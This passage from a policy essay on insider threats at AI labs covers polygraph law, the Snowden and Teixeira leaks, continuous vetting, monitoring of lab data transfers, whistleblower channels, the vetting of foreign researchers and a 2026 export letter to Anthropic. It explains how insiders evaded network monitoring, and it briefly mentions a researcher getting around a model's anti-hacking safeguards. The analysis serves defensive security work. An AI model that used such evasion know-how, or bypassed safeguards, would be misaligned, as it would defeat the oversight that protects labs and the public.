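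Sternstein reports that, on current research, AI analysis of speech, voices or faces has about a 50:50 chance of spotting a lie. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told her he knew of no reliable cues to deception that humans or AI could detect. Greg Rinckey, a lawyer for people with clearance problems, would welcome something better than the current equipment but wanted to know how accurate it was. Mark Zaid, another lawyer in the field, worried that examiners would get a conclusion from the software instead of drawing one from the charts. People tend to trust automated advice even when they have evidence against it, so a human examiner may not catch the software's mistakes.

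Better scoring software is a more modest goal that could help. Two examiners reading the same charts, as in Wen Ho Lee's case, would at least start from the same score. The National Research Council thought that computer analysis might improve accuracy somewhat, but that nobody had shown it to be better than ordinary scoring. Software also cannot tell whether someone is sweating because they are a spy or because they are afraid of being mistaken for one.

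The official who defended the new models said that researchers had trained them mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies, a weakness the committee also found in the older research. It would also still be a problem that spies are rare. If a new tool caught 75% of spies and cleared 75% of honest people, it would flag about 1,250 innocent employees at a lab of 5,000 with five spies.

### What the law allows a lab to do

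The law largely rules out polygraph screening for most AI lab staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or employees, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). *Employee Rights*, the department's workplace notice, states that employers may not even ask someone to take a test. They also may not punish anyone for refusing. A lab therefore could not avoid the ban by calling the test voluntary.

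Three exemptions might apply to an AI lab. The most useful covers an employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft, sabotage or industrial espionage. The employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects they were involved. It must explain that suspicion in writing. After finding the hidden recorder in its conference room, OpenAI might have been able to ask an employee whom cameras had filmed nearby to take a polygraph, but not everyone in the building. The employee could refuse, and the company could not dismiss them for refusing or failing the test without other evidence. This exemption fits the science fairly well because it limits the test to a known event and a small group.

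Another exemption covers security firms that guard certain sensitive facilities or assets, including proprietary information. A company that supplied guards to a lab might be able to test applicants for those jobs, but the lab could not use the exemption to test its researchers.

The government's exemption is broader. The Department of Energy says the act does not stop federal agencies from testing their own staff. They may also test employees of Defense Department contractors, employees of intelligence agencies' contractors, and any contractor's employee whose duties involve Top Secret information or a special access programme. A lab engineer who supports a model on a classified Pentagon network could therefore face a government polygraph. But the exemption only lifts the ban, and does not let the government require people who train commercial models to take the test. If Congress classified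 frontier research and put lab staff through clearances, as Leopold Aschenbrenner wants, many could fall within the exemption without any change to the 1988 act.

State law can be stricter. California, for example, forbids private employers to demand a polygraph as a condition of getting or keeping a job.

The federal act's definition of a lie detector also includes voice-stress analysers and similar devices used to judge a person's honesty. The exemption for investigating a loss allows only a polygraph, which the act defines as an instrument that records breathing, heart activity and sweating. A lab that used AI to judge from applicants' voices whether they were lying would therefore risk breaking the law.

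## Whether monitoring catches insiders in time: Snowden and Teixeira

An agency may polygraph an employee once every few years, but it can record their activity on its computers every day. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both maintained computer systems for American intelligence organisations, and the networks they used logged much of what they did. Snowden copied documents at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2012 and 2013, while the government was still building its insider-threat programs. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted intelligence online in 2022 and 2023, when those programs and continuous vetting were supposed to be working.

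### Edward Snowden at the NSA

The fullest official account of Snowden's case is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff spent two years on it, but they didn't interview Snowden or his NSA colleagues, to avoid disturbing a possible trial. Instead, they relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The published text has many redactions.

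Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and had passed a polygraph before the CIA hired him in 2006 to run computer and telephone systems. Over seven months, his supervisor at a foreign post recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour. In 2009 he applied to an NSA contractor, Perot Systems. The NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing against him and approved him.

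The CIA's adverse entry on Snowden reached the database after the NSA had checked it, and the NSA received no alert. In 2010, Dell, which had bought Perot, tried to move him to CIA work. The CIA saw the entry and refused him access. But by early 2012 he was working for the NSA again, as a systems administrator in Hawaii.

Snowden's five-yearly reinvestigation should have brought together what the two agencies knew about him. US Investigations Services (USIS), a private company that did background checks for the government, finished it in May 2011 and reported no problems. Government reviewers later called it "incomplete". The investigators had not verified his time at the CIA or spoken to his supervisors there, nor did they check his account of a past security violation he had reported himself. The only character references they obtained were from his mother and his girlfriend.

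In January 2014, the Justice Department accused USIS of fraud, alleging that it had sent the government at least 665,000 investigations without the required quality checks, which its staff called "dumping" or "flushing". That was about 40% of its work over the period, according to POGO's *DOJ Sues Firm that Screened Edward Snowden and Navy Yard Shooter*. The Center for Public Integrity reported that USIS also reviewed other contractors' checks, so the government was paying it to catch the kind of poor work it was accused of doing. USIS settled by giving up claims to at least $30 million in payments, according to Legal Newsline's *Background check company settles with U.S. DOJ over FCA allegations*.

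The complaint did not establish whether Snowden's file was among the 665,000, and a better check might not have stopped him. His CIA supervisors would have described a young man who argued with managers and went over their heads, and an adjudicator could reasonably have cleared him anyway.

### How the copying went unnoticed

According to the committee, Snowden began copying files in bulk on 12 July 2012. He used two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll, which were on the NSA's network so that administrators could download many files over slow connections. When internal web pages had numbered addresses, he wrote short scripts to collect them all.

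He then used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' network drives. He also persuaded several co-workers to give him their login credentials, which let him read material his own account could not open. One of those co-workers later lost his clearance and resigned.

The NSA looked for abnormal traffic on its network, but Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so his copying resembled his work and set off no alert. A fellow administrator noticed how much space he was using on his personal drive and asked about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and no one pursued it further.

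Snowden also had to get the files out of the building. The NSA logged every action on ordinary desktop computers connected to the network. In August 2012, he asked for a setup, common in Hawaii at the time, in which a desktop computer was used only to run a virtual one hosted elsewhere. This left a gap he could exploit, though most of the details are redacted in the published text. When he moved to another contractor in March 2013, his new desk didn't have this setup, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours to remove more documents. Apparently nobody asked why he was there.

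The committee named three fairly simple measures that would have greatly reduced the theft or stopped it:

- automatic detection of the misuse of tools like wget;
- physically disabled USB ports and disc drives for staff who did not need them;
- a rule that two people must take part in any transfer to removable media.

Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had also not yet installed newer leak-detection software at the Hawaii site, because the network there lacked the capacity to run it well. A fast-growing lab could easily leave the same gap for the same reason.

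Snowden told his supervisor in May 2013 that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him on 3 June, when he failed to return. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, almost eleven months after he began copying documents and the same day *The Guardian* published the first article based on them.

### Why he did it

Snowden said he wanted the public to know about the government's mass surveillance and to decide whether to accept it. He gave documents to journalists and let them choose what to publish. One of the programs he exposed collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the program went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended it in that form.

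In *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), the House Intelligence Committee, which approved the report unanimously, called Snowden a "disgruntled employee" and pointed out that a manager had reprimanded him about two weeks before he began bulk copying. Snowden has said his breaking point was the Director of National Intelligence's testimony to Congress in March 2013, but by then he had been copying for eight months.

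Critics called the review biased, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports. An article carried by Common Dreams (2016) described the committee's summary as one-sided and contemptuous of fact. The review itself contains some of the evidence. The committee accused Snowden of lying about a high-school equivalency diploma, but conceded in a footnote that one of his associates claimed to have seen official records of it. The committee also said he removed 1.5 million documents. Snowden told *Vanity Fair* in 2014 that a similar government figure counted everything he had ever handled digitally.

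Snowden's colleagues remember his views differently, so their accounts don't establish his motive. One recalled him saying, years before the leak, that the government had overreached on surveillance, while another remembered him having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. He may well have been both angry with his managers and sincere in his objections to surveillance.

Someone who leaks for reasons of conscience leaves different evidence from a recruited spy. Snowden didn't need secret payments or meetings with a handler, so a search of his bank records might have found nothing. The committee asked the Director of National Intelligence to consider whether vetting should look for different information to find people like him. But Snowden also meant the documents to become public, so the NSA was certain to learn of the theft. A spy with the same access could have kept working at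 the agency, and the NSA might have taken much longer to find him.

### The order of 2011 and its standards

In October 2011, nine months before Snowden began copying files, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies to set up insider-threat programs. Each agency also had to assess its own compliance and appoint a senior official responsible for protecting its classified network. The order created a National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write common standards and check agencies' progress.

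Obama issued the minimum standards for insider-threat programs in November 2012, when Snowden had already been copying classified files for four months. An agency must monitor users on its classified networks. Its insider-threat team must have access to personnel, security and counterintelligence records, and staff trained to combine them and respond. Employees must take training in recognising warning signs within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

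After Snowden's leak, the NSA drew up a list of improvements called Secure the Net, which included two-person control over removable media and fewer administrators with special powers. Many of them, including some simple ones, were unfinished a year later, and four were still outstanding in August 2016. That month, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or fully installed the technology to oversee them. A lab that hopes to fix its own access problems quickly should worry that an agency with the NSA's budget, expertise and motive had still not finished after more than three years.

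### What continuous vetting checks

Snowden's case showed how much an agency could miss between investigations. In September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. USIS had done background checks on both men. The two cases helped persuade the government to move from periodic reinvestigation towards continuous vetting.

The automated checks cover seven kinds of record:

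- terrorism databases;
- foreign travel;
- reports of suspicious financial activity;
- criminal records;
- credit records;
- commercial and public records, such as court judgments;
- records of the person's eligibility for a clearance.

Analysts at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency discard alerts that are mistaken, trivial or already known to the government. An investigator gathers the facts on the rest, and an adjudicator decides what to do. The person flagged may only have to explain a debt or arrange to repay it, but an agency can suspend their access while it investigates something serious.

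The Defense Department said in October 2021 that it had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. The security agency's examples of success mostly concern crime. In one, it received an alert about an attempted-murder warrant for a clearance holder whose next reinvestigation was years away. The old system would have left that person with a clearance for far longer, so continuous vetting is an improvement.

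Nobody has shown how well continuous vetting finds spies. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Director of National Intelligence develop a plan to measure the performance of continuous evaluation, as it was then called. Counts of people enrolled and alerts received do not show how many dangerous insiders the checks missed. The checks also detect unpaid bills much more easily than secret meetings.

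The checks can only find misconduct that leaves a trace in an outside record, such as a credit report or police database. Copying files and chatting privately online leave no such trace. User activity monitoring is supposed to cover what happens on the agency's own computers.

### Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard

In March 2018, Teixeira's high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talking about Molotov cocktails and guns and making racial threats. He said he had been discussing a video game. The local police refused him a firearms permit because of the remarks. When he later asked them to reconsider, he cited his new position of trust with the government.

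Teixeira's clearance investigators learned about the school incident, and the government still cleared him for Top Secret material in 2021. Adjudicators often excuse something a teenager said, and they should, since most such teenagers never leak secrets. But the adjudicators in his case did not tell his unit about the incident. The Air Force inspector general thought the unit might have acted sooner on his later behaviour if it had known.

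Teixeira maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod, a job that gave him access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the Pentagon's Top Secret network. From early 2022, he shared intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat platform Discord. He first typed out passages from documents and later posted photographs of printed pages. He seems to have wanted to inform and impress his friends, and prosecutors did not accuse him of working for a foreign state.

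Teixeira kept his access even though his supervisors knew about three incidents, which are described in memos that prosecutors filed in court. In September 2022, someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop. In October, he asked suspiciously specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and they ordered him to "cease and desist on any deep dives" into such material. In January 2023, a master sergeant saw him reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his job.

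The inspector general found that some members of the unit knew enough to report Teixeira to security officials but deliberately did not, because they feared the officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that the leak would probably have ended several months earlier if any of three people had come forward. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) also lists the unit's poor security culture among the main causes.

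The unit's leaders encouraged computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission they supported, which made it hard to tell curiosity from misconduct. According to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023), the inspector general found that people confused access to a system with a need to know what was on it. On night shifts, staff could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed.

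The network's logs also contained evidence against Teixeira. Prosecutors said that in July 2022 he had used his government computer to search for terms connected with several mass shootings. On 6 April 2023, the day newspapers reported the leak, he searched intelligence reports for the word "leak". Investigators used records like these to build the case after they had identified him, but as with Robert Hanssen's searches at the FBI, the records had not led anyone to stop him earlier.

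The documents Teixeira posted had spread from his friends' server to larger ones, then to Telegram and Twitter. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, more than a year after his first posts. He pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. A court-martial added a dishonourable discharge in 2025.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, "for dereliction in the performance of duties", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*. It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley. It also reassigned the mission of the wing's intelligence group to other units, and the group had not resumed it by December, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

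The reforms after Snowden failed in Teixeira's unit even though the information was available. A background investigator and several supervisors each knew part of it, and part was recorded on the network. An insider-threat team is supposed to combine such pieces, but it can't if supervisors don't share what they know.

### Cases since Teixeira

The table compares three recent cases with Snowden's and Teixeira's, which gives some idea of whether the government now notices insiders sooner. The dates come from court records and press reports, and the insiders may have started earlier than their first known acts.

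| Insider | First known act | Discovery | Gap | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | July 2012 | June 2013 | 11 months | News articles and his absence from work |
| Teixeira | Early 2022 | April 2023 | More than a year | Documents spreading online |
| Asif Rahman | Spring 2024 | October 2024 | About six months | Documents on Telegram |
| Nathan Laatsch | March 2025 | March 2025 | Weeks at most | A tip to the FBI |
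| Peter Williams | 2022 | Late 2024 for the theft, mid-2025 for the thief | Two to three years | A stolen product in an outsider's hands |

Rahman, a CIA analyst, began printing Top Secret documents and taking them home in the spring of 2024. On 17 October he printed two that described Israel's preparations to strike Iran. He photographed them and passed them on, and they appeared on Telegram the next day. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia less than four weeks after the leak, but he had been taking documents for months before it. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison in June 2025.

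Laatsch worked on computers in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, so he knew how the agency watched its staff. Prosecutors say he emailed a friendly foreign government in March 2025 to offer it secrets because he disagreed with the Trump administration. After the FBI received a tip, an undercover agent posed as an official of that government. Laatsch allegedly copied classified information by hand onto notepaper and hid the pages in his clothes, which would have avoided any alert about printing or downloads. Cameras recorded him doing this because the FBI already suspected him. Agents arrested him in late May.

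Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. He admitted selling at least eight components of these tools to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency over about three years. As a senior manager, he had wide access to the company's secure network and could carry files out on a portable drive.

In late 2024 the company learned that one of its products had leaked, and Williams took part in the inquiry. The company dismissed another employee, who denies leaking anything. Williams kept selling stolen material while he was in contact with the FBI about the theft. He confessed in mid-2025 and later received a sentence of more than seven years. A monitoring program will not catch a manager who is stealing if it reports to him, so a lab should have someone outside the management chain who can review its most senior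 users' activity.

As far as the public record shows, none of these discoveries began with an automated alert. But if software flags an employee on the first day and the agency quietly removes their access, journalists may never hear of it.

A fourth case is more encouraging. After Teixeira's arrest, the State Department reviewed its own systems for similar problems. According to prosecutors, the review led to Abraham Lemma, a contractor who had been copying intelligence reports since December 2022 and passing information to Ethiopia. His activity had been in the records for months before the review found it. The FBI arrested him in August 2023.

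### Ordinary traffic at an AI lab

An NSA administrator who moved thousands of files looked normal because moving files was his job. At an AI lab, many more people routinely move large amounts of data. During training, software regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights and can each be terabytes in size. Engineers copy checkpoints between data centres, load them onto hundreds of machines to serve customers, and pass them to colleagues for testing. Researchers download large datasets, clone whole code repositories and start computing jobs that run overnight.

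Their work also changes quickly. An engineer may spend March on training data and April on a new chip, opening files in April that she has never opened before. Monitoring software will flag her if it compares her with her own past activity. Comparing her with her new team may avoid that false alarm, but it will also miss a thief whose whole team handles the same files. AI coding agents make monitoring harder still, because an agent can read thousands of files in a few minutes under the account of the person who started it.

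Suppose, for illustration, that a lab monitors 600 researchers for 250 working days a year, or 150,000 researcher-days. If the software wrongly flags 1% of honest days, it will produce about 1,500 false alerts a year, or six every working day. If one researcher steals files on ten days and the software catches half of them, about one alert in 300 will be real. An analyst who has checked 299 harmless alerts may accept a plausible excuse for the next one, as Snowden's colleague did.

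Monitoring has an advantage over a polygraph here. An analyst can check most alerts in minutes by asking a manager or looking up the project, and an innocent researcher need not lose anything. The lab can also search old logs again when it learns something new, as the State Department did.

A lab can make detection easier by monitoring places where normal behaviour is simple to define. Staff copy checkpoints within the network all day, but almost nobody has a reason to send one outside it. The lab could require engineers to link each large transfer to an approved job and investigate transfers that have none. It could also plant decoy documents about projects that don't exist, since few people would have an honest reason to copy one. These measures work best when access is already restricted, because there are fewer legitimate transfers to sort through.

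Monitoring works much less well for research secrets. Linwei Ding evaded Google's monitoring software by using a notes application, and a researcher who repeats a method from memory leaves nothing unusual in the logs.

### Monitoring and people who report dangers

An employee who plans to report a safety problem can look a lot like one who plans to steal. She may collect test results from another team, save copies in case someone deletes them, work late and contact a lawyer or an official. She may also be angry with her managers, which insider-threat training treats as a warning sign.

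Leopold Aschenbrenner's departure from OpenAI shows how discipline for leaking can become tangled with complaints about security. He says the company formally warned him for sharing his security memo with board members, and later dismissed him over a document he shared with outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive from it. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but other employees could easily conclude that complaining is risky.

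Nobody has measured how many AI researchers keep quiet because their employer watches them, but some indirect evidence suggests that people change their behaviour when they feel watched. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Snowden's disclosures. Looking up an article is very different from reporting an employer, and an employee who could lose a career and company stock has more reason to be cautious than a Wikipedia reader.

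The usual reply is to give employees a protected channel for raising concerns, so that they have no need to leak and monitors have no reason to treat a report as a threat. Executive Order 13587 bars insider-threat programs from trying to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The House committee argued that Snowden had such channels, including an inspector general and the committee itself, and ignored them. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with any oversight official.

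Snowden answers that the channels would not have protected him as a contractor. The committee replied that the law let contractors bring complaints to Congress and that Defense Department rules forbade retaliation, though it acknowledged that the main statute did not expressly prohibit reprisals. Congress gave intelligence contractors stronger protections in 2018, which suggests the earlier ones had gaps. Snowden could also point to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped with an inspector general's inquiry into a wasteful surveillance program. Prosecutors later charged Drake under the Espionage Act over his contacts with a reporter, then dropped the serious charges in 2011 in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

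Monitoring can also intrude on the channel whistleblowers use to make complaints. In 2014, the intelligence agencies' inspector general told Congress that CIA counterintelligence staff had come across and read emails between congressional staff and officials who handled whistleblowers' complaints during routine monitoring. Even if nobody misused the emails, future whistleblowers would have good reason to wonder whether others would read their complaints.

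AI labs have fewer rules to follow than the CIA but can borrow the same idea. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone at the company with power to act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report and monthly updates on their reports. Federal trade-secret law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

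An anonymous reporting form on the company network offers little anonymity if security staff can see who opened it. A lab could run the reporting channel through an outside firm, exclude it from monitoring, and require someone independent to approve any search of a whistleblower's activity. A thief might file a complaint to gain some protection, so the lab would still need to be able to investigate copying unrelated to the complaint.

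Security depends on staff being willing to speak up. Teixeira's supervisors kept quiet because they did not trust security officials to respond sensibly. A researcher who believes that any report will end a colleague's career, or her own, has the same reason to stay quiet when a colleague copies files.

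## Whether foreign-national researchers can be vetted

Background investigations work best on people who have spent their adult lives in the United States, where investigators can check court and bank records and interview former neighbours. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security.

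MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked only at education. Its Global AI Talent Tracker recorded where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their first degrees and where they worked. Among the top researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States. In 2019, the shares were 27% and 31%. Just Security gives 38% as the Chinese-educated share of all authors at leading conferences, but this seems to be a mistake, because MacroPolo's figure covers only people working in the United States.

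Neither study counts foreign nationals. A researcher born in Beijing who has become a US citizen is foreign-born but can hold a clearance. An American who earned her first degree at Oxford is foreign-educated but has always been a citizen. The labs don't publish their employees' citizenship, so outsiders can't tell how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude. The number would be large, but the share is probably well below 70%.

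The law sorts people by immigration status, which these studies do not record.

| Status | Can hold a clearance? | Might a lab need a licence to show them controlled technology? | Does federal law protect them from a citizens-only hiring rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No, limited access only | No | Usually |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | No, limited access only | No | Yes |
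| Worker on a temporary visa | No, limited access only | Yes | Not under the main ban |

### Clearances for non-citizens

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for US citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen limited access to classified information if it has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise that a particular project needs. The agency must be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life. The person may not see anything more sensitive than the government would release to their country of citizenship.

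The industrial security rule allows defence contractors to obtain a limited access authorisation for a foreign national in "rare circumstances". The authorisation goes no higher than Secret and does not cover intelligence or nuclear weapons data. The contractor must show that no suitable American is readily available.

A British specialist might qualify for limited access because the United States shares many secrets with Britain. It shares practically none with China, so a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not qualify, even after 15 years in California. If Congress required clearances for frontier AI research, limited access would therefore do very little for Chinese researchers, the largest group of foreign-trained researchers.

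Naturalised citizens can apply for clearances on the same terms as people born in the United States, and the 1995 order forbids discrimination by national origin. But family ties abroad can still count against them under the guideline on foreign influence. The Defense Department's appeal board has held that an applicant with family in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" to show that those ties are not a security risk. A naturalised researcher with parents in Shanghai can cite her American husband, children and house as evidence of her ties to the United States, but she has little control over where her parents live.

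### How export law treats foreign staff

Most foreign researchers at AI labs never apply for a clearance, but export law can still restrict their work. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the Commerce Department treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export."

Suppose a lab wants a Chinese citizen on a work visa to test whether an unreleased model would help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The lab first has to determine whether the model's answers could contain controlled technology. Published information is exempt, but a capable model might describe unpublished production methods. The lab then checks her immigration status and her country. The Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if she had become a Canadian citizen, it would treat sharing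 the technology with her as an export to Canada.

For some technology, the lab can use an exception for nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the lab would have to apply for a licence. Each application covers one person and includes her résumé, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. The lab has to keep her away from the controlled work until officials decide.

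The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter. If a model's answers included technical data about a weapon, the department's policy would be to refuse the lab licences for Chinese nationals. The rules also count every citizenship a foreign person has ever held, so the policy would still apply to a Chinese researcher who became Canadian. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to elicit weapons information, but not away from the models altogether.

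Companies manage this through a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that labs also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. A lab can't rely only on locking up controlled files, as a chip manufacturer might, because its models can generate controlled information that nobody has stored.

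Export-control rules cover much less of a lab's work than one might expect. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added the weights of advanced models to the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Export law also classifies employees by citizenship or immigration status, not trustworthiness, so it treats a recently arrived permanent resident like a citizen and someone who has held a visa for ten years as a foreign person.

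### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could impose a new control on one company within hours. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited by Just Security. The industry objected, and President Trump left the idea out of his 2 June executive order on advanced AI. The order instead set up a voluntary process in which companies show new models to the government before release.

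On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required "an individually-validated license" before Anthropic gave either of two AI models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend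 access* (2026) said that the order included the company's own foreign employees and that it was disabling both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at such short notice.

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that the reported bypass had found only minor flaws and that other public models could find them too. Nothing in the public account suggests that a foreign employee did anything wrong.

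The order still alarmed staff well beyond Anthropic. "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" one Anthropic employee asked, according to NDTV. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told his staff that the company had argued to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026). Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argues that if every lab faced the same restriction, developing frontier models could become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them.

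The restriction was slightly narrower than many people assumed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that export law's definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents. The licence requirement therefore did not apply to Anthropic engineers with green cards, and a similar letter to OpenAI would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder there.

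Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the authority to send the letter. One of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, yet the letter applied equally to Canadians. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely was not an export. The Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model itself. Staff who work directly with the weights probably do, so the government would have a stronger argument for restricting them than for restricting customers.

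On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for some approved organisations and their foreign employees. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees", whatever their nationality or job. That suggests they had not been the government's main concern. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

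The department has kept the option of doing this again. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, did not need review by other departments. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global (2026)). As of the start of December, no general ban on foreign lab staff was publicly known. Congress was then considering stricter export controls after a scandal involving Nvidia and chip sales to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

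### Records and relatives abroad

People who want to restrict foreign researchers reasonably argue that background checks can miss evidence held abroad. An American investigator can confirm that a candidate studied at Tsinghua University, but can't ask the Chinese police about her, search Chinese intelligence files or speak freely with her old colleagues, so the check may find nothing damaging even if such evidence exists.

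The case of Ji Chaoqun shows how a foreign intelligence service can exploit gaps in vetting. Ji came to Chicago from China to study engineering and joined the US Army Reserve in 2016 through a programme for foreigners with skills the military needed. On his clearance form, he denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years. In fact, he was working for a Chinese intelligence officer, for whom he had bought background reports on eight engineers and scientists in the United States. All eight were born in China or Taiwan, and the officer saw them as possible recruits. A judge sentenced Ji to eight years in prison in 2023.

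Chinese officials have also used relatives to put pressure on people in the United States. In 2017, people working for Beijing flew a former official's elderly father from China to New Jersey to press his son to go home and face corruption charges. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the scheme in 2023. They were trying to bring back a fugitive, not recruit a spy, but the same pressure could work on a researcher with access to something Beijing wants. Vetters can find out that she has parents in China, but they can't predict what she would do if someone threatened them.

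China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Legal scholars disagree about how far it applies to Chinese citizens abroad. An intelligence service can threaten someone's parents with or without a legal basis, so the law is better evidence of what the Chinese government expects than of what any particular citizen will do. It would not formally bind a researcher who had become an American citizen, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality, but it would still bind her relatives.

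Katherine Herbig's study of American spies also gives some support to the case for restriction. She found that people who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens and to have relatives or other ties abroad. But she studied Americans, so her figures can't show how often foreign nationals spy. Americans with foreign relatives have also become more common, which would produce some of the increase even if such ties didn't make anyone more likely to spy.

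### How much a ban would help

In a 2021 study, Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, counted 1,485 people caught in espionage or related crimes on American soil from 1990 to 2019. About 60% of them were foreign-born. The annual rate was about one in 2.2 million among foreign-born residents, compared with one in 13.1 million among native-born Americans.

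Foreign-born residents were therefore about six times as likely to be caught. That ratio probably overstates the difference in spying rates, because investigators find more spies in groups they watch more closely. Nowrasteh's count also includes illegal exporters who never worked for the company whose technology they shipped.

But suppose the ratio is right, and 1,200 of a lab's 3,000 employees are foreign-born. Suppose also, as in the earlier calculation, that a foreign service has a 0.1% chance of recruiting the average employee in a year. The chance would then be 0.2% for each foreign-born employee and about 0.033% for everyone else. By the same formula, the service would have a 95% chance of recruiting at least one employee that year.

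If the lab dismissed all 1,200 foreign-born employees, it would avoid two or three recruits a year, but the chance of having a spy would only fall to 45%. A ban would also give the foreign service a reason to spend more on recruiting Americans, which would raise that figure. If the lab instead kept everyone but gave only 30 people access to the weights, with the same proportion of foreign-born staff, the chance of a recruit among those 30 would be about 3%.

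Access limits protect training methods less well, so the argument for restricting people is stronger there. But a lab also needs foreign talent most for research on those methods.

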